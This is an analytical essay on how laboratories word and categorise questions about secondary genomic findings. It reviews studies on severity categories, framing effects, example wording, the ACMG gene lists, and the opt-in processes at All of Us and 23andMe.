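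Sixteen recent carrier-screening patients commented on earlier versions in focus groups. They disagreed about whether they would want to know about adult-onset conditions, so the team kept that category. This is a sound reason, since there is little point in separating two categories if nearly everyone would answer the same way for both.

"Serious" was the default, so a condition that fitted several categories usually went there. The category therefore includes both Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which most people do not survive beyond their twenties, and phenylketonuria, in which a strict diet can prevent the effects on learning. Korngiebel and colleagues call their boundaries subjective. In one useful refinement, a laboratory that found a variant known to cause only a mild form of a serious disease would not report it to someone who had declined mild conditions.

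In *Patients' ratings of genetic conditions validate a taxonomy to simplify decisions*, Leo, McMullen and colleagues (2016) checked an earlier form of the five categories against the views of 193 women who had recently had carrier screening. Each woman read descriptions of four of twenty conditions and rated how controllable, predictable, visible and severe each one was on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave about 37 usable ratings per condition. The average profiles of the categories differed in sensible ways, except that "mild" and "serious" had nearly the same profile. The ratings of individual conditions supported the categories less well.

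| Condition | Experts' category | Severity | Controllability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay-Sachs disease (infantile) | Shortened lifespan | 6.68 | 1.89 |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Serious | 6.41 | 2.72 |
| Phenylketonuria | Serious | 6.12 | 5.12 |
| Wilson disease | Serious | 4.58 | 5.92 |
| Ataxia with vitamin E deficiency | Mild | 5.41 | 5.62 |
| Hypohidrotic ectodermal dysplasia | Mild | 5.35 | 5.54 |
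| Gaucher disease type 1 | Adult onset | 4.82 | 3.87 |
| Alkaptonuria | Adult onset | 1.95 | 4.68 |

The women rated five of the ten "serious" conditions as less severe than two of the three "mild" ones. They also rated Gaucher disease, which the experts had placed in the adult-onset category, as less predictable than the only condition in the "unpredictable" category. Small differences mean little with 37 ratings per condition, and the short descriptions may have misled the women. The researchers suspected that their description of phenylketonuria made it sound untreated, which would explain its high score. Still, the spread within "serious" is much larger than the average difference between "serious" and "mild".

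The bigger limitation is that a woman can rate two conditions as equally severe and controllable but want to know about only one of them. The survey also asked about the desire to know one's genetic risk, which is more relevant, but the validation is based on the four attributes. It shows that women and experts largely agree about what the diseases are like, but it doesn't show whether a woman who says yes to "serious conditions" would say yes to each of them.

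### Age and organ

A line based on age of onset assumes that people mind having to wait. Somebody who learns at thirty about a disease that starts at sixty has three decades to dread it or prepare for it. Parents choosing for a child have another reason to draw the line by age of onset, since a child who isn't tested now can decide as an adult.

"Adult onset" covers very different diseases in different schemes. The women in the Kaiser Permanente survey rated adult-onset conditions as the least severe category. These included alkaptonuria, which mainly causes joint trouble in later life, and hereditary haemochromatosis, an iron overload that doctors can treat fairly well. Huntington's disease was not among them, because a single copy of its mutation is enough to cause it and carrier screening looks for conditions inherited in other ways. In a test that does include Huntington's disease, the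 same label covers some of the worst results a laboratory can report. A person's answer about adult-onset conditions in one scheme therefore can't be assumed to apply in the other.

Sorting by organ or type of disease uses terms people already know, such as "heart". One company that Bunnik and colleagues mention sold a "cardio scan" separately from its complete scan, and a participant in Brothers and colleagues' focus groups suggested sections for heart conditions and blood diseases. But knowing the body part gives a person little idea of what they could do with the news. A question about "cancer", for example, would have covered breast and ovarian cancer, for which there was effective screening and prevention, and pancreatic cancer, for which there was not. In the Columbia survey, more than 90% of people wanted to hear about a risk of breast or ovarian cancer, while 90% or fewer wanted to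 hear about a risk of pancreatic cancer.

### What happened when parents could choose

*Participant Satisfaction With a Preference-Setting Tool* (Holm, Iles and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised experiment on how much choice to offer over genetic results. The researchers asked parents of patients at Boston Children's Hospital to imagine that their child had joined a biobank, a store of samples and data for research, and randomly assigned each parent to one of four policies. The biobank would return no genetic results, return all of them, let the parent choose between all and none, or let the parent choose categories of results. About 11,400 parents received the survey, and 2,718 (24%) completed it. Most respondents were white, college-educated women.

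All the parents first watched a five-minute video about genetics. Those who could choose categories then made their choices in three steps. First they decided whether they wanted results about preventable conditions, non-preventable ones, both or neither, and those who chose neither stopped there. Next they chose severe conditions, non-severe ones or both. Finally they could opt out of mental illness, developmental and learning disorders, degenerative diseases that start in childhood, and adult-onset conditions that cannot be prevented in childhood. The researchers added these exceptions because parents in earlier interviews had found such conditions especially sensitive, which suggests that severity and preventability were not enough on their own.

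The parents saw a grid of forty named conditions only after this. It showed which results they would receive and which the biobank would withhold. Twenty genetics professionals at the hospital had sorted the conditions. An asterisk marks those that a parent could have removed in the third step.

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | Asthma, familial high cholesterol, type 2 diabetes, melanoma, peanut allergy, deep vein thrombosis, aortic aneurysm, childhood hereditary colon cancer, malignant hyperthermia, alcoholism* | Type 1 diabetes, leukaemia, juvenile arthritis, polycystic ovary syndrome, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Batten disease*, Rett syndrome*, autism*, bipolar disorder*, Huntington's disease*, Alzheimer's disease* |
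| Not severe | Tooth cavities, constipation, acid reflux, kidney stones, lactose intolerance, dog allergy, iron deficiency, weak response to ibuprofen, slow response to local anaesthetic | Poor vision, seasonal allergies, underactive thyroid, sleep apnoea, vitiligo, essential tremor, Turner syndrome, mitral valve prolapse, attention deficit disorder*, generalised anxiety* |

A parent would often notice asthma without a genetic test, whereas familial high cholesterol can damage the arteries for years without symptoms. A genetic test result is therefore much more useful for high cholesterol than for asthma, although both are in the same category. Malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics, matters mainly when the child needs an operation.

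The cell for severe conditions that nobody can prevent is even more mixed. It puts polycystic ovary syndrome with Batten disease, which destroys a child's brain functions and usually kills by the teens or twenties. It also includes type 1 diabetes and leukaemia, which can be treated but not prevented. A parent who said no to avoid hopeless news would also have refused news about diseases that doctors routinely treat. The exceptions only partly help, because Duchenne muscular dystrophy has no asterisk, so a parent who opted out of degenerative childhood diseases would still have heard about it.

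The form also apparently could not record one common-sense preference. If the second step asked about severity only once, as the paper's description suggests, a parent could not ask for everything except conditions that were both severe and unpreventable. To leave out that group, the parent would have had to give up either all the severe conditions or all the unpreventable ones, or use the exceptions to remove part of the group.

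After seeing the grid, the parents rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Parents who finished | Satisfaction with the process | Satisfaction with the results | Stopped partway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No results | 421 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 4.1% |
| All results | 422 | 6.50 | 6.09 | 5.8% |
| Choice of all or none | 849 | 6.65 | 6.06 | 8.4% |
| Choice of categories | 1,026 | 7.30 | 7.00 | 10.5% |

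Parents who chose categories were the most satisfied with the results, by nearly a point. Those who chose between all and none were no more satisfied than those who simply received everything. The four groups did not differ significantly in how many parents thought the biobank would be harmful (5% to 7%). Among parents who would get nothing, those who feared finding out something unwelcome were more satisfied than those who did not. Holm and colleagues conclude that detailed choice pleases people most but that a choice of all or none may be good enough.

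That conclusion is about parents' satisfaction, not how well the categories fit their preferences. A parent can like having a choice without checking forty conditions one by one, and can be satisfied overall while disliking two of the results. No child had a test, so nobody experienced the consequences of an answer.

The experiment did include something much closer to a measure of misfit. After seeing the named conditions, parents in the two groups with a choice could change their answers. A parent who did so had either found that the category answer produced the wrong list or reconsidered what they wanted. The paper does not report how many did this, although one of its stated aims was to evaluate how stable preferences were. It used the final ratings of parents who changed their answers, so the scores in those two groups partly reflect a second attempt that the other parents did not get.

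### Starting from diseases people know

Brothers and colleagues talked to 110 adults in ten focus groups at Vanderbilt University. Some at first opposed filtering results at all, but most soon thought of reasons for it. They generally wanted a computer to apply their choices before anyone looked, so that no doctor would know a result and withhold it. This would also remove the kindly doctor's problem, since a doctor who has not seen a result can't reveal it by staying silent.

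When people explained what they would refuse, they repeatedly named particular diseases, especially ones they had seen. One woman said she would not want to know her Alzheimer's risk if her mother had the disease. The invented woman whose mother died of dementia had the same reason for refusing. Family experience was so important to the participants that many assumed the clinic would use each patient's family history to decide which choices to offer. A scheme based on severity or treatability cannot account for these differences in experience, because it puts a disease in the same category for everyone.

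The evidence that experience plays a role is suggestive but limited. It comes from group discussions, and Alzheimer's disease was an example in the moderators' guide, which partly explains why people mentioned it so often. In the Columbia survey, people who had the condition under study, or had an affected child, were about as likely as others to want every result, but this hardly tests the claim because most of the results offered concerned different diseases.

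The team turned its findings into a questionnaire called the Preferences Instrument for Genomic Secondary Results. It has only thirteen items on diseases or small groups of diseases, such as "heart attack, heart rhythm problem, or stroke", and people can complete it without help. Someone who wants no secondary findings can say so at the start. Ten focus group members tried a draft, and the team added diabetes and the risk of having a child with autism because people noticed they were missing. All ten said the groupings did not stop them from recording what they wanted.

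The thirteen answers are also supposed to reveal a pattern that predicts what a person would want for findings not on the list. If a person says yes to every item, the laboratory assumes that they want every possible finding. Brothers and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. It seems safest for people who answer every item the same way, but someone who refuses to learn about a disease because a parent had it may not be following a rule that applies to other diseases.

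The first trial involved 200 parents of children with developmental delay or intellectual disability. The share who wanted to know their risk ranged from 89.5% for obesity to 97% for the heart and stroke item. Overall, 87% of fathers and 80% of mothers wanted everything, and three fathers wanted nothing. A few white parents said no only to the risk of having a child with sickle cell disease, because they thought it could not apply to them. Their "no" looked the same on the form as a "no" from someone who dreaded the answer.

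The laboratory found secondary findings in 22 parents and withheld a result from only one, a father with a variant that causes a dangerous heart muscle disease. He had said no to the heart and stroke item. His wife had a variant for a related condition, which gave the genetic counsellor a plausible reason, other than his own result, to raise the subject with him again. He repeated that he did not want such results, so his broad answer matched his wishes in the only case where a result was withheld. The trial provides less evidence about extending answers to unlisted diseases, because the laboratory mostly looked for variants in 56 genes on a professional list of treatable conditions.

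### Testing a category before using it

The most direct test, which the Boston experiment nearly carried out, is to ask a few dozen people about the category and then about each condition in it, using descriptions they can understand. Researchers can then count the people whose separate answers disagree with their broad one, and note which conditions caused the disagreement. It's best to look separately at those who don't want to know everything, because otherwise their disagreements will be hard to see among the large majority who say yes throughout.

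A designer can find the worst problems with a category before asking anyone, by picking its two least similar conditions and trying to imagine a reasonable person who wants to hear about only one. Such a person is easy to imagine if the category contains both polycystic ovary syndrome and Batten disease. If a single dreaded disease causes most of the trouble, asking about it separately is simpler than redrawing all the categories. The testing company 23andMe did this when it asked for separate consent to results on breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease.

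Two experts should also sort the conditions independently, because a patient can't know whether saying yes to a category covers a disease if specialists can't agree which category it belongs in. The Kaiser Permanente committee had the most difficulty with "mild" and "serious", the same pair that the women in the survey barely distinguished.

Each added distinction between categories lengthens the form, and more people may abandon a longer one. In the Boston surveys, 10.5% of participants dropped out partway through the longest survey, compared with 4.1% for the shortest. A distinction should stay if enough people answer differently on its two sides. The form must also let them record that difference, so its designers should check that someone can ask to learn about severe conditions only when they are preventable, without giving up results about milder ones.

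Finally, people should be able to state exceptions in their own words. In the trial of the thirteen-item questionnaire, genetic counsellors asked every parent whether they had wishes that the form had missed. All of them said it had captured what they wanted, but the question takes only a minute, and it lets someone whose mother had Alzheimer's disease refuse that one result and hear the rest.

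## Wording the broad question: abstract labels and concrete descriptions

Once a laboratory has chosen its categories, it has to describe them to people who haven't seen the list of conditions in each one. It could ask the woman with hearing loss only whether she wants to hear about "serious health risks", or it could also explain which diseases it means, how likely they are and what doctors can do about them. Most of the evidence on how much the description matters comes from two studies, which seem to conflict. In Germany, people refused more often when the questions became more detailed. In the United States, half of the people who had refused changed their minds after reading a fuller description.

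### More detail, more refusal

Flatau and colleagues collected questionnaires from 518 adults in 2014. About two thirds answered on paper, mainly at the university hospital in Göttingen, and the rest online. The sample consisted of patients, people seeking genetic counselling, health workers and members of the public, and it does not represent Germany as a whole. The questionnaire started with general statements, such as "I want to know about any disease I have that is found incidentally". Later questions described particular situations, naming a disease and explaining its consequences and what doctors could do about it.

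| What people imagined learning about | Would not want to know |
| --- | --- |
| Any disease they had (general question) | 3–4% |
| Any risk of a genetic disease (general question) | 14% |
| Risk that a past depression will return | 5% |
| Breast cancer, with prevention and treatment available | 9% |
| Dementia | 10% |
| Heart attack, with no special treatment available | 17% |
| A muscle-wasting disease starting at 30 to 40 | 21% |
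| Various cancers that nobody can prevent | 25% |

Flatau and colleagues explain the difference between the general questions and the scenarios with construal level theory, which holds that people who think about something in general terms concentrate on its main purpose, while people who think about it in detail also notice its side effects. The main purpose of a medical test is to help the patient, so a general question brings the benefits to mind, while a description of wasting muscles also brings the distress to mind. If this is right, someone who says yes to a vague question may underestimate how much an actual result would upset them.

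The theory's basic claim, that people think more abstractly about things that are distant, for example in time or space, is in some doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. People who imagined doing things in the more distant future described them more abstractly, but the effect was only 9% as large as in the original 1998 experiment. Distance in space had no clear effect. In a reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory blame inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations, and report a new study in which distance in time did have an effect.

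This dispute doesn't settle whether Flatau and colleagues are right, because their explanation relies on a different step, from abstract thinking to a focus on benefits. But it is a reason not to accept their explanation just because the theory is well known, especially since simpler explanations fit the German figures.

### Problems with the German comparison

The general question about diseases is a poor baseline for most of the scenarios because it concerned a disease the person already has, while the scenarios mostly concerned risks. The general question about risks is a closer match, and 14% of respondents refused that information. Three of the six scenarios had lower refusal rates and three had higher ones, with an average of 14.5%. On this comparison, adding detail hardly changed the average refusal rate. The scenarios mainly showed how much people's answers differed from one disease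 to another.

The difference between the two general questions was much larger. They were about equally abstract, but people refused roughly four times as often when the question concerned a risk instead of a disease. Among the 47 physicians and medical students, refusal rose from 4% for a disease to 28% for a risk. A laboratory that asks about "any genetic findings" doesn't tell people whether it means diseases or risks.

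The general questions also let people answer that they wanted to know only if prevention was possible. Going by the paper's breakdown by profession, about 12% chose this answer for diseases and 15% for risks. The scenarios about cancer and heart disease apparently allowed only "yes", "no" and "I don't know". To be consistent, people who had chosen the conditional answer would have to refuse news of an unpreventable cancer. Judging by the general answers, 29% would not want to hear about an unpreventable risk, counting both these people and those who refused outright. In the cancer scenario, 25% refused. The general question predicted the share of refusals fairly well, as long as people could state their condition. However, these are totals, and individuals may have changed their answers in both directions.

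Some of the differences between scenarios come from their content, not from how concretely they are described. In one set of questions, Flatau and colleagues asked people to imagine being 18 and having a genetic defect. They changed only the age at which the disease would start, so the descriptions were equally concrete. Among people with twelve or thirteen years of schooling, 19% would refuse to hear about a disease starting at 20, 18% about one starting at 40, and 33% about one starting at 60.

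Everyone saw the general questions first, and their answers had no consequences for them. A fair test of whether concrete wording changes answers would randomly assign people to see either a label or a description of the same set of diseases. The gap between answers to general and particular questions can also be small. In *Attitudes of healthy volunteers to genetic testing in phase 1 clinical trials*, 90% of participants favoured the return of incidental findings, and they were only slightly less interested when the example was an untreatable cancer with a very low risk.

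### More detail, less refusal

In *Exploring the Motivations of Research Participants Who Chose Not to Learn*, Schupmann, Miner and colleagues (2021) studied real choices made by people in a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) registry for research on how genes and the environment affect health. Of the 8,843 participants who had agreed to sequencing and stated a preference about secondary findings, 165 (1.9%) had refused them. The consent form had vaguely offered to tell participants about "a gene change that is important to you or your family's health".

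More than a year later, the researchers invited all 165 refusers and 330 of the acceptors to an online survey, and 83 refusers and 148 acceptors replied. The researchers asked participants what they remembered, then explained that researchers would report a finding only if it involved a serious, treatable disease and the evidence was strong. Participants then made a second, binding choice. This time, 41 of the 83 refusers accepted and 6 of the 148 acceptors refused.

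The people who switched got the extra detail from a few lines in an online survey, and many of them didn't know that they had originally refused. The survey asked what they thought their original answer was before it gave them any new information. A press release from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the NIH, *NIH researchers find many people want secondary genomic findings after initially refusing*, instead describes them as changing their minds after their healthcare provider gave them more detail.

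| What the refusers thought they had chosen | Accepted the second time | Refused again | Share who switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To accept | 30 | 8 | 79% |
| To refuse | 11 | 34 | 24% |

Of the 41 people who switched, 30 believed that they had accepted all along. Some may have ticked the wrong box. Others may have refused deliberately, forgotten, and assumed that they had said yes because they would say yes now. For the people in the first row, the second choice may simply have been a correction. The second row is more relevant to whether detail changes a considered refusal, and about a quarter of the people in it switched.

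When nearly everyone wants to say yes, rare mistakes can account for a large share of refusals. If only 80 of the 8,843 participants wanted to refuse, and everyone had a 1% chance of ticking the wrong box, about 88 people would have refused by mistake and 79 on purpose. The total of 167 is almost exactly what the registry recorded. If the researchers had asked these 167 people again in the same words, just over half would have accepted. The error rate is invented, so this example can't establish what happened, but the result could have come about without the description persuading anyone.

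Schupmann and colleagues acknowledge that asking a second time may have caused some of the change. They had no control group, such as refusers who were asked again in the original wording. There is some evidence that a reminder alone can change people's minds. In *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting*, only two of ten interviewees who had declined a cancer gene test said they would make the same decision again. Three asked for the test after the researchers invited them to the interview, one of them right after the first email. People who agree to discuss a refusal may be less firm about it than those who don't, but an email invitation contains little that could correct a misunderstanding about genetics.

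Six of the acceptors who replied, or 4.1%, switched to refusal. At the same rates across the registry, about 350 of the 8,678 acceptors would have switched to refusal and about 80 refusers to acceptance, raising the number of refusals from 165 to about 435. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, and the rate may be too high because the researchers deliberately invited extra Black acceptors. Black participants in the registry refused about twice as often as white ones, so Black acceptors may be more likely to switch. But even at 1.5%, near the bottom of the plausible range, 130 acceptors would have switched, still more than the 80 or so refusers. So it is quite possible that the fuller description, or the second request, would have raised refusal overall, as the scenarios seemed to do in Germany.

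### What people imagine when they read a label

Even so, detail seems to have made some people more likely to refuse and others less likely, and construal level theory explains only the first effect. A better explanation is that people judge a category by the few examples they picture when they read its label, since nobody can think through hundreds of conditions before ticking a box. Detail then changes their answer if it changes what they picture, and the direction depends on what they had wrongly imagined. A description that mentions untreatable cancers will put off people who had imagined only useful news, and one that rules out untreatable diseases will reassure people who had expected them.

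*The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* reports experiments in which people estimated how much they ate of various kinds of food. They seemed to consider only a few foods in each category. Unusual examples changed their answers more than typical ones did, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found something similar when people judged how likely a category of events was. Naming unusual events in the category lowered the estimates, while naming typical ones made no difference.

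The evidence from the two genetic studies is more mixed. Before reading the description, most NIH participants expected nearly every kind of finding on a list they saw. They expected fewer kinds afterwards, so the description clearly corrected some of their expectations. However, the acceptors had been more likely than the refusers to expect news about untreatable diseases, so fear of such news can't be the main reason people refused. Some acceptors presumably wanted this news, and a description that narrows the category could disappoint them. Its effect therefore depends on what people want as well as what they imagine. In Germany, nobody asked the participants which diseases they had in mind when they answered the general questions.

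A small Japanese study also loosely fits the explanation. Yamamoto, Shimizu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of genome cohort participants' genetic knowledge and preferences*, asked 112 people, most of them over 60, about six categories of results before and after an hour-long workshop on genetics. The wish to know fell slightly for every category except adult-onset diseases that doctors can act on, such as hereditary breast cancer, where better information gives people the least reason to lose interest. But the workshop taught genetics in general and did not describe the contents of each category. The study also had no comparison group, and people who scored higher on genetic knowledge were no more or less keen to have their results.

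### How examples steer the answer

Examples are the easiest way to make a label more concrete, but people may then think only of the examples. Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, asked 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media. For a random half, the question included the words "like Facebook and Twitter". In that half, 14.3% had quite a lot or a great deal of confidence, compared with 21.0% in the other half.

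The examples did not make people consider more platforms. Both groups thought of four to five on average, but those who saw the examples were less likely to think of Snapchat. This effect was small, came mostly from Slovenia and did not appear among people with higher education. It is still a little surprising, since nearly eight in ten people thought of Facebook with or without the examples, and it suggests that typical examples are not always harmless.

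For genetic findings, examples also affect how much weight people give to rare diseases. Suppose the laboratory asks the woman with hearing loss about "serious health risks, such as cancer or dementia", and she gives the two examples equal weight. In the earlier table, learning about the cancer risk is worth +10 to her and learning about dementia is worth −10, so she can't decide. But she is ten times as likely to have the cancer risk. Weighted by their chances, the two are worth +0.100 and −0.010, so she should clearly accept. If the laboratory gives dementia as its only example, she will probably refuse a category that is good for her on balance.

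A fair question therefore needs examples from both sides of any likely disagreement, and should say roughly how common each is. Familiar examples add less. *Parents' motivations, concerns and understanding of genome sequencing* reports that many parents interviewed in Britain remembered that the extra findings could include cancer, so a designer should name something they would not have thought of, such as an inherited heart muscle disease. If a fair example makes many people change their answer to the whole category, the laboratory should split the category. Examples also leak more information if the question goes only to people with a finding, since naming dementia would make them suspect that condition.

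### Saying what the category leaves out

People can't tell from a list of examples what the category leaves out. Some of the British parents thought they would hear about diabetes, Huntington's disease or sickle cell disease, but the laboratory wasn't looking for any of these. One couple thought they could choose individual conditions, but they could only accept or decline the whole set.

Such mistakes can do harm in two ways. A father who expects the list to include Huntington's disease may refuse the results to avoid learning about it, and so miss news of a treatable cancer risk. A mother who expects the same but accepts the results may hear nothing about Huntington's and conclude that she doesn't carry the mutation. One sentence naming the best-known diseases that the laboratory will not look for would help them both. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided giving an example of an untreatable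 adult disease because they feared offending people who had it. A laboratory can largely avoid giving offence by saying that it will not look for Huntington's disease, without calling the disease hopeless.

*Incidental Findings with Genomic Testing* points out that professionals and patients may understand "medically actionable" differently, so it is also better to describe what doctors can do. Words such as "check-ups, medicine or surgery" are harder to misread, and they show that a useful result can be a burden. Flatau and colleagues sensibly recommend mentioning possible distress and discrimination before people decide.

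### Room for "it depends"

In the German questionnaire, people who knew the subject were more likely to choose the conditional answer. When asked about risks, 24% of physicians and medical students chose "only if prevention is possible", compared with 14% of people outside health care. Without that option, the people who chose it would have had to say yes or no, and either answer would have misrepresented them.

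A conditional answer is useful only if the laboratory can apply it without guessing. "Only if doctors can prevent or treat it" works if the laboratory has already sorted its list of diseases by whether doctors can prevent or treat them. "It depends" doesn't work as an instruction, though it is a good reason to arrange a conversation. Some people may also choose it just to get through the form, so whoever offers that option should be prepared to follow up.

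### Keeping the wording neutral

Adding information to a question can also pressure people to answer one way. Dwyer, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Framing Effects on Decision-Making for Diagnostic Genetic Testing*, asked 1,012 people to imagine that they might have one of two diseases and to decide whether to add a genetic test to the standard ones. When the question only presented the two options, 79% chose the test. With five other wordings, between 83% and 91% did. One of the most effective wordings included what most other people choose, and another emphasized that the result would allow them to inform relatives at risk.

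This experiment was about taking a test to diagnose an illness, not about hearing unrelated results, and the participants were online workers with nothing at stake. But it was properly randomised, unlike the comparisons in Germany and at the NIH. Participants were about equally satisfied with their decisions whichever wording they saw, and had equally little regret. A laboratory therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect whether its wording influences people's choices. It is safest to leave out what other people choose, and to mention relatives as a fact about the result, not as a duty.

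For the treatable half of the earlier example, a question that follows this advice might read:

> We can also check your DNA for inherited risks of serious diseases that doctors can treat or help prevent. About 15 people in 1,000 have one. Most are risks of cancer, and the rest are risks of heart disease. If we found one, doctors could offer you check-ups, and perhaps medicine or surgery. The news might worry you, and your relatives might have the same risk. We will not look for Huntington's disease or Alzheimer's disease, so you could have a risk of either even if you hear nothing from us. Would you want us to tell you what we find?

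The possible answers could be "yes", "no", "only some of these (please say which)" and "I would like to talk to someone first". The question is about a hundred words long and can be read in a minute, but it would need testing on people like those who will receive it.

### Checking that the answer is the one they meant

People may answer even a clear question without much thought, particularly when it comes at the end of a long consent form for something more urgent. In *Delivering genome sequencing for rapid genetic diagnosis in critically ill children*, a mother who learned that she had a BRCA variant recalled agreeing to such findings "not really thinking through" what they would mean for her relatives. In *Opening the "black box" of informed consent appointments for genome sequencing*, researchers observed 21 appointments and could not tell in 13 of them whether people had understood the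 part about secondary findings.

Asking separately may help people remember what they decided. Several of the British parents could not recall their decision 4 to 14 weeks after the appointment. In *Evaluation of a two-step model of opportunistic genomic screening*, which offered patients extra screening as a separate step, everyone who answered the final survey remembered their decision at least five months later. This is only weak evidence that the separate step made the difference, because the two groups differed in other ways and patients who answer a third survey are probably unusually engaged.

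A laboratory can check understanding by showing people a short list of findings and asking which ones the laboratory would report, much as the NIH survey did. It can also repeat their answer back to them ("You have asked us not to tell you about treatable risks of cancer and heart disease. Is that right?") and let them correct it. With the invented error rate of 1%, this would reduce mistaken refusals in the registry from about 88 to about one, provided that people rarely make the same mistake twice. Everyone should get the same check, including those who said yes, because asking only the people who refused suggests that they gave the wrong answer.

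## Asking about named conditions before anything is found

A single answer to a broad question has to cover many conditions, however carefully the laboratory words the question. The laboratory could avoid this by giving everyone the same list of named conditions in advance and asking about each one separately. The woman with hearing loss could then say yes to breast cancer and no to early dementia. She would learn nothing about her own genome from the list, since everyone gets the same one. However, the list could be very long.

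### The time a full list takes

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) recommends a minimum list of genes for laboratories to check for secondary findings. The current version, *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025), has 84 genes under 40 diseases or groups of diseases. Doctors can do something useful about all of these diseases.

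If each person spent a minute per disease reading a short description and thinking about the answer, the list of 40 would take 40 minutes. Few people's answers would ever be needed. All of Us, a large research programme run by the NIH, expected 2% to 3% of participants to have a significant result on an earlier version of the list. If 10,000 people completed the list, they would give 400,000 answers. At a rate of 2.5%, the laboratory would use about 250 of them.

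Even fewer answers would change what people are told. In the Columbia survey, about a quarter of people wanted some results but not others. If each of them would refuse a tenth of the list, asking only for a broad yes would reveal about 6 of the 250 findings to people who did not want them.

| Time per disease | Time per person | Hours per 10,000 people | Hours per unwanted result prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
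| 15 seconds | 10 minutes | 1,700 | 270 |
| 1 minute | 40 minutes | 6,700 | 1,100 |
| 3 minutes | 2 hours | 20,000 | 3,200 |

The middle row assumes that selective people refuse a tenth of the list, which is a guess. If they refused half, the figure would fall to about 210 hours per unwanted result.

Tired people also make mistakes. At the invented error rate of 1% used earlier, a third of people would tick at least one wrong box out of 40. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the laboratory only uses the answer about a condition the person has. Two or three of the 250 would miss news they wanted, the same as with one broad question. But if fatigue raised the error rate to 4%, about ten would miss it. The seven extra missed results, all about treatable conditions, would outnumber the six unwanted results that the list prevented.

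Some people may stop responding. In the US research network eMERGE, sites that gave participants extra chances to opt out told fewer of them their results, according to the National Academies' *Process for the Return of Genetic Results (Session 4)* (2023). Across the network, 36% of the undisclosed results belonged to people who had declined passively and 9% to people who had said no. The sites also differed in other ways, so the extra chances to opt out may not fully explain the lower rate of disclosure.

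### Unfamiliar names and changing lists

*Communication Strategies in a Direct-to-Consumer Context* (Sturm, 2022) describes a couple who bought 23andMe tests for Christmas in 2019. The husband turned out to have MUTYH-associated polyposis, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colon cancer. Neither of them had heard of it, nor had anyone at the hospital or clinic where his wife worked as a nurse. Doctors found 80 to 100 polyps in his colon and eventually removed the colon. The company picked this story because it ended well, but it's hard to see how he could have said, from the disease's name alone, whether he wanted to know if he had it.

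All of Us found that people could misunderstand even a general scientific term. Some who tested its materials thought the end of "pharmacogenomics" had to do with economics, so the programme renamed that report "Medicine and Your DNA". The ACMG list includes more specialised terms, such as "hereditary paraganglioma-pheochromocytoma syndrome".

A named disease can also be a small category. Variants in one of the three genes that the ACMG added in 2025 cause adrenoleukodystrophy. In some people, mostly boys, the disease destroys the brain, and doctors can treat this if they catch it early. The same variants can also cause a form with stiffness and bladder trouble that no treatment can slow. A man might want to hear about the first risk but not the second, and a single question about adrenoleukodystrophy doesn't let him choose one without the other. The ACMG group did distinguish between the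 risks for most women with a single variant. These women mainly risk the untreatable form, so the group told laboratories not to report the variant.

The list also grows. All of Us used a version with 59 genes, 25 fewer than the current one, so a person who had answered item by item would have given no instructions about the genes added since. A broad answer covers new genes too. For example, on 12 January 2026 the testing company Baylor Genetics started checking the three newest genes for patients who opt in to secondary findings. This works well for patients who want to know about everything treatable, but less well for a patient who said yes with the old list in mind.

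### One report at a time

All of Us reduced the work by spreading the choices out. Participants first said whether they wanted DNA results in general. Mary's Center's *Learn About Your Genetic Ancestry When You Join All of Us* (2022) told people who were joining that the programme would contact them again when it was ready to create a particular report and ask whether they wanted it.

Before each choice, participants went through a few screens about the benefits and risks. They could then answer "yes", "no" or "maybe later", as Hoban, Brazel and colleagues (2022) describe in *Engagement and Feedback on Genetic Ancestry and Trait Results*. The programme generated a report only after a participant answered "yes", so nobody could have based the invitation on its contents.

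However, participants could not choose which disease risks to learn about, although they could decline to see just their earwax type. They could choose the disease-risk report, the report on medicines, both or neither, but the disease-risk report covered all 59 genes. Someone who wanted news about heart disease could not refuse news about cancer.

Of the 171,776 people eligible for ancestry and trait results, 69% viewed their ancestry and 70% viewed at least one trait. Uptake of health results was lower at first. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* reports that by April 2023, four months after the programme began returning health results, it had notified about 51,000 people and about half had accepted. Some of the other half had probably not answered yet, rather than refused.

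The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) reports that the programme had returned more than 733,000 results of all kinds, but All of Us' *DNA and Research* says that it stopped offering them after 2024. The programme told participants that it would delete any health result they had not viewed by 22 November 2024 (All of Us' *Downloading Your Research DNA Results*), so anyone still undecided by then could no longer choose to see theirs later.

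### Locks that every customer sees

23andMe asks about a few sensitive conditions by name and groups the rest in one category. Customers first choose whether they want health reports. Those who say yes then choose whether to see reports on Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, certain BRCA variants and MUTYH-associated polyposis, according to 23andMe's instructions. They can add a report later or hide one, but they can't unlearn what they have read. 23andMe (2026) confirmed in June that the Alzheimer's report still appears only if a customer opts in to it.

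The company may already have a customer's data when it asks for these choices, but the questions reveal nothing about the results as long as all customers get the same ones and believe that they do. In 2013 a customer wrote in an article for the Californian broadcaster KQED that she had paid $99 in the hope of learning that she didn't have the Alzheimer's risk variant. When the website asked whether she really wanted to see her result, her heart raced, and she noticed that her husband had not had the same prompt. There may have been an innocent reason, such as a change to the website, but she had no way of knowing. She went ahead and learned that she had one copy of the variant.

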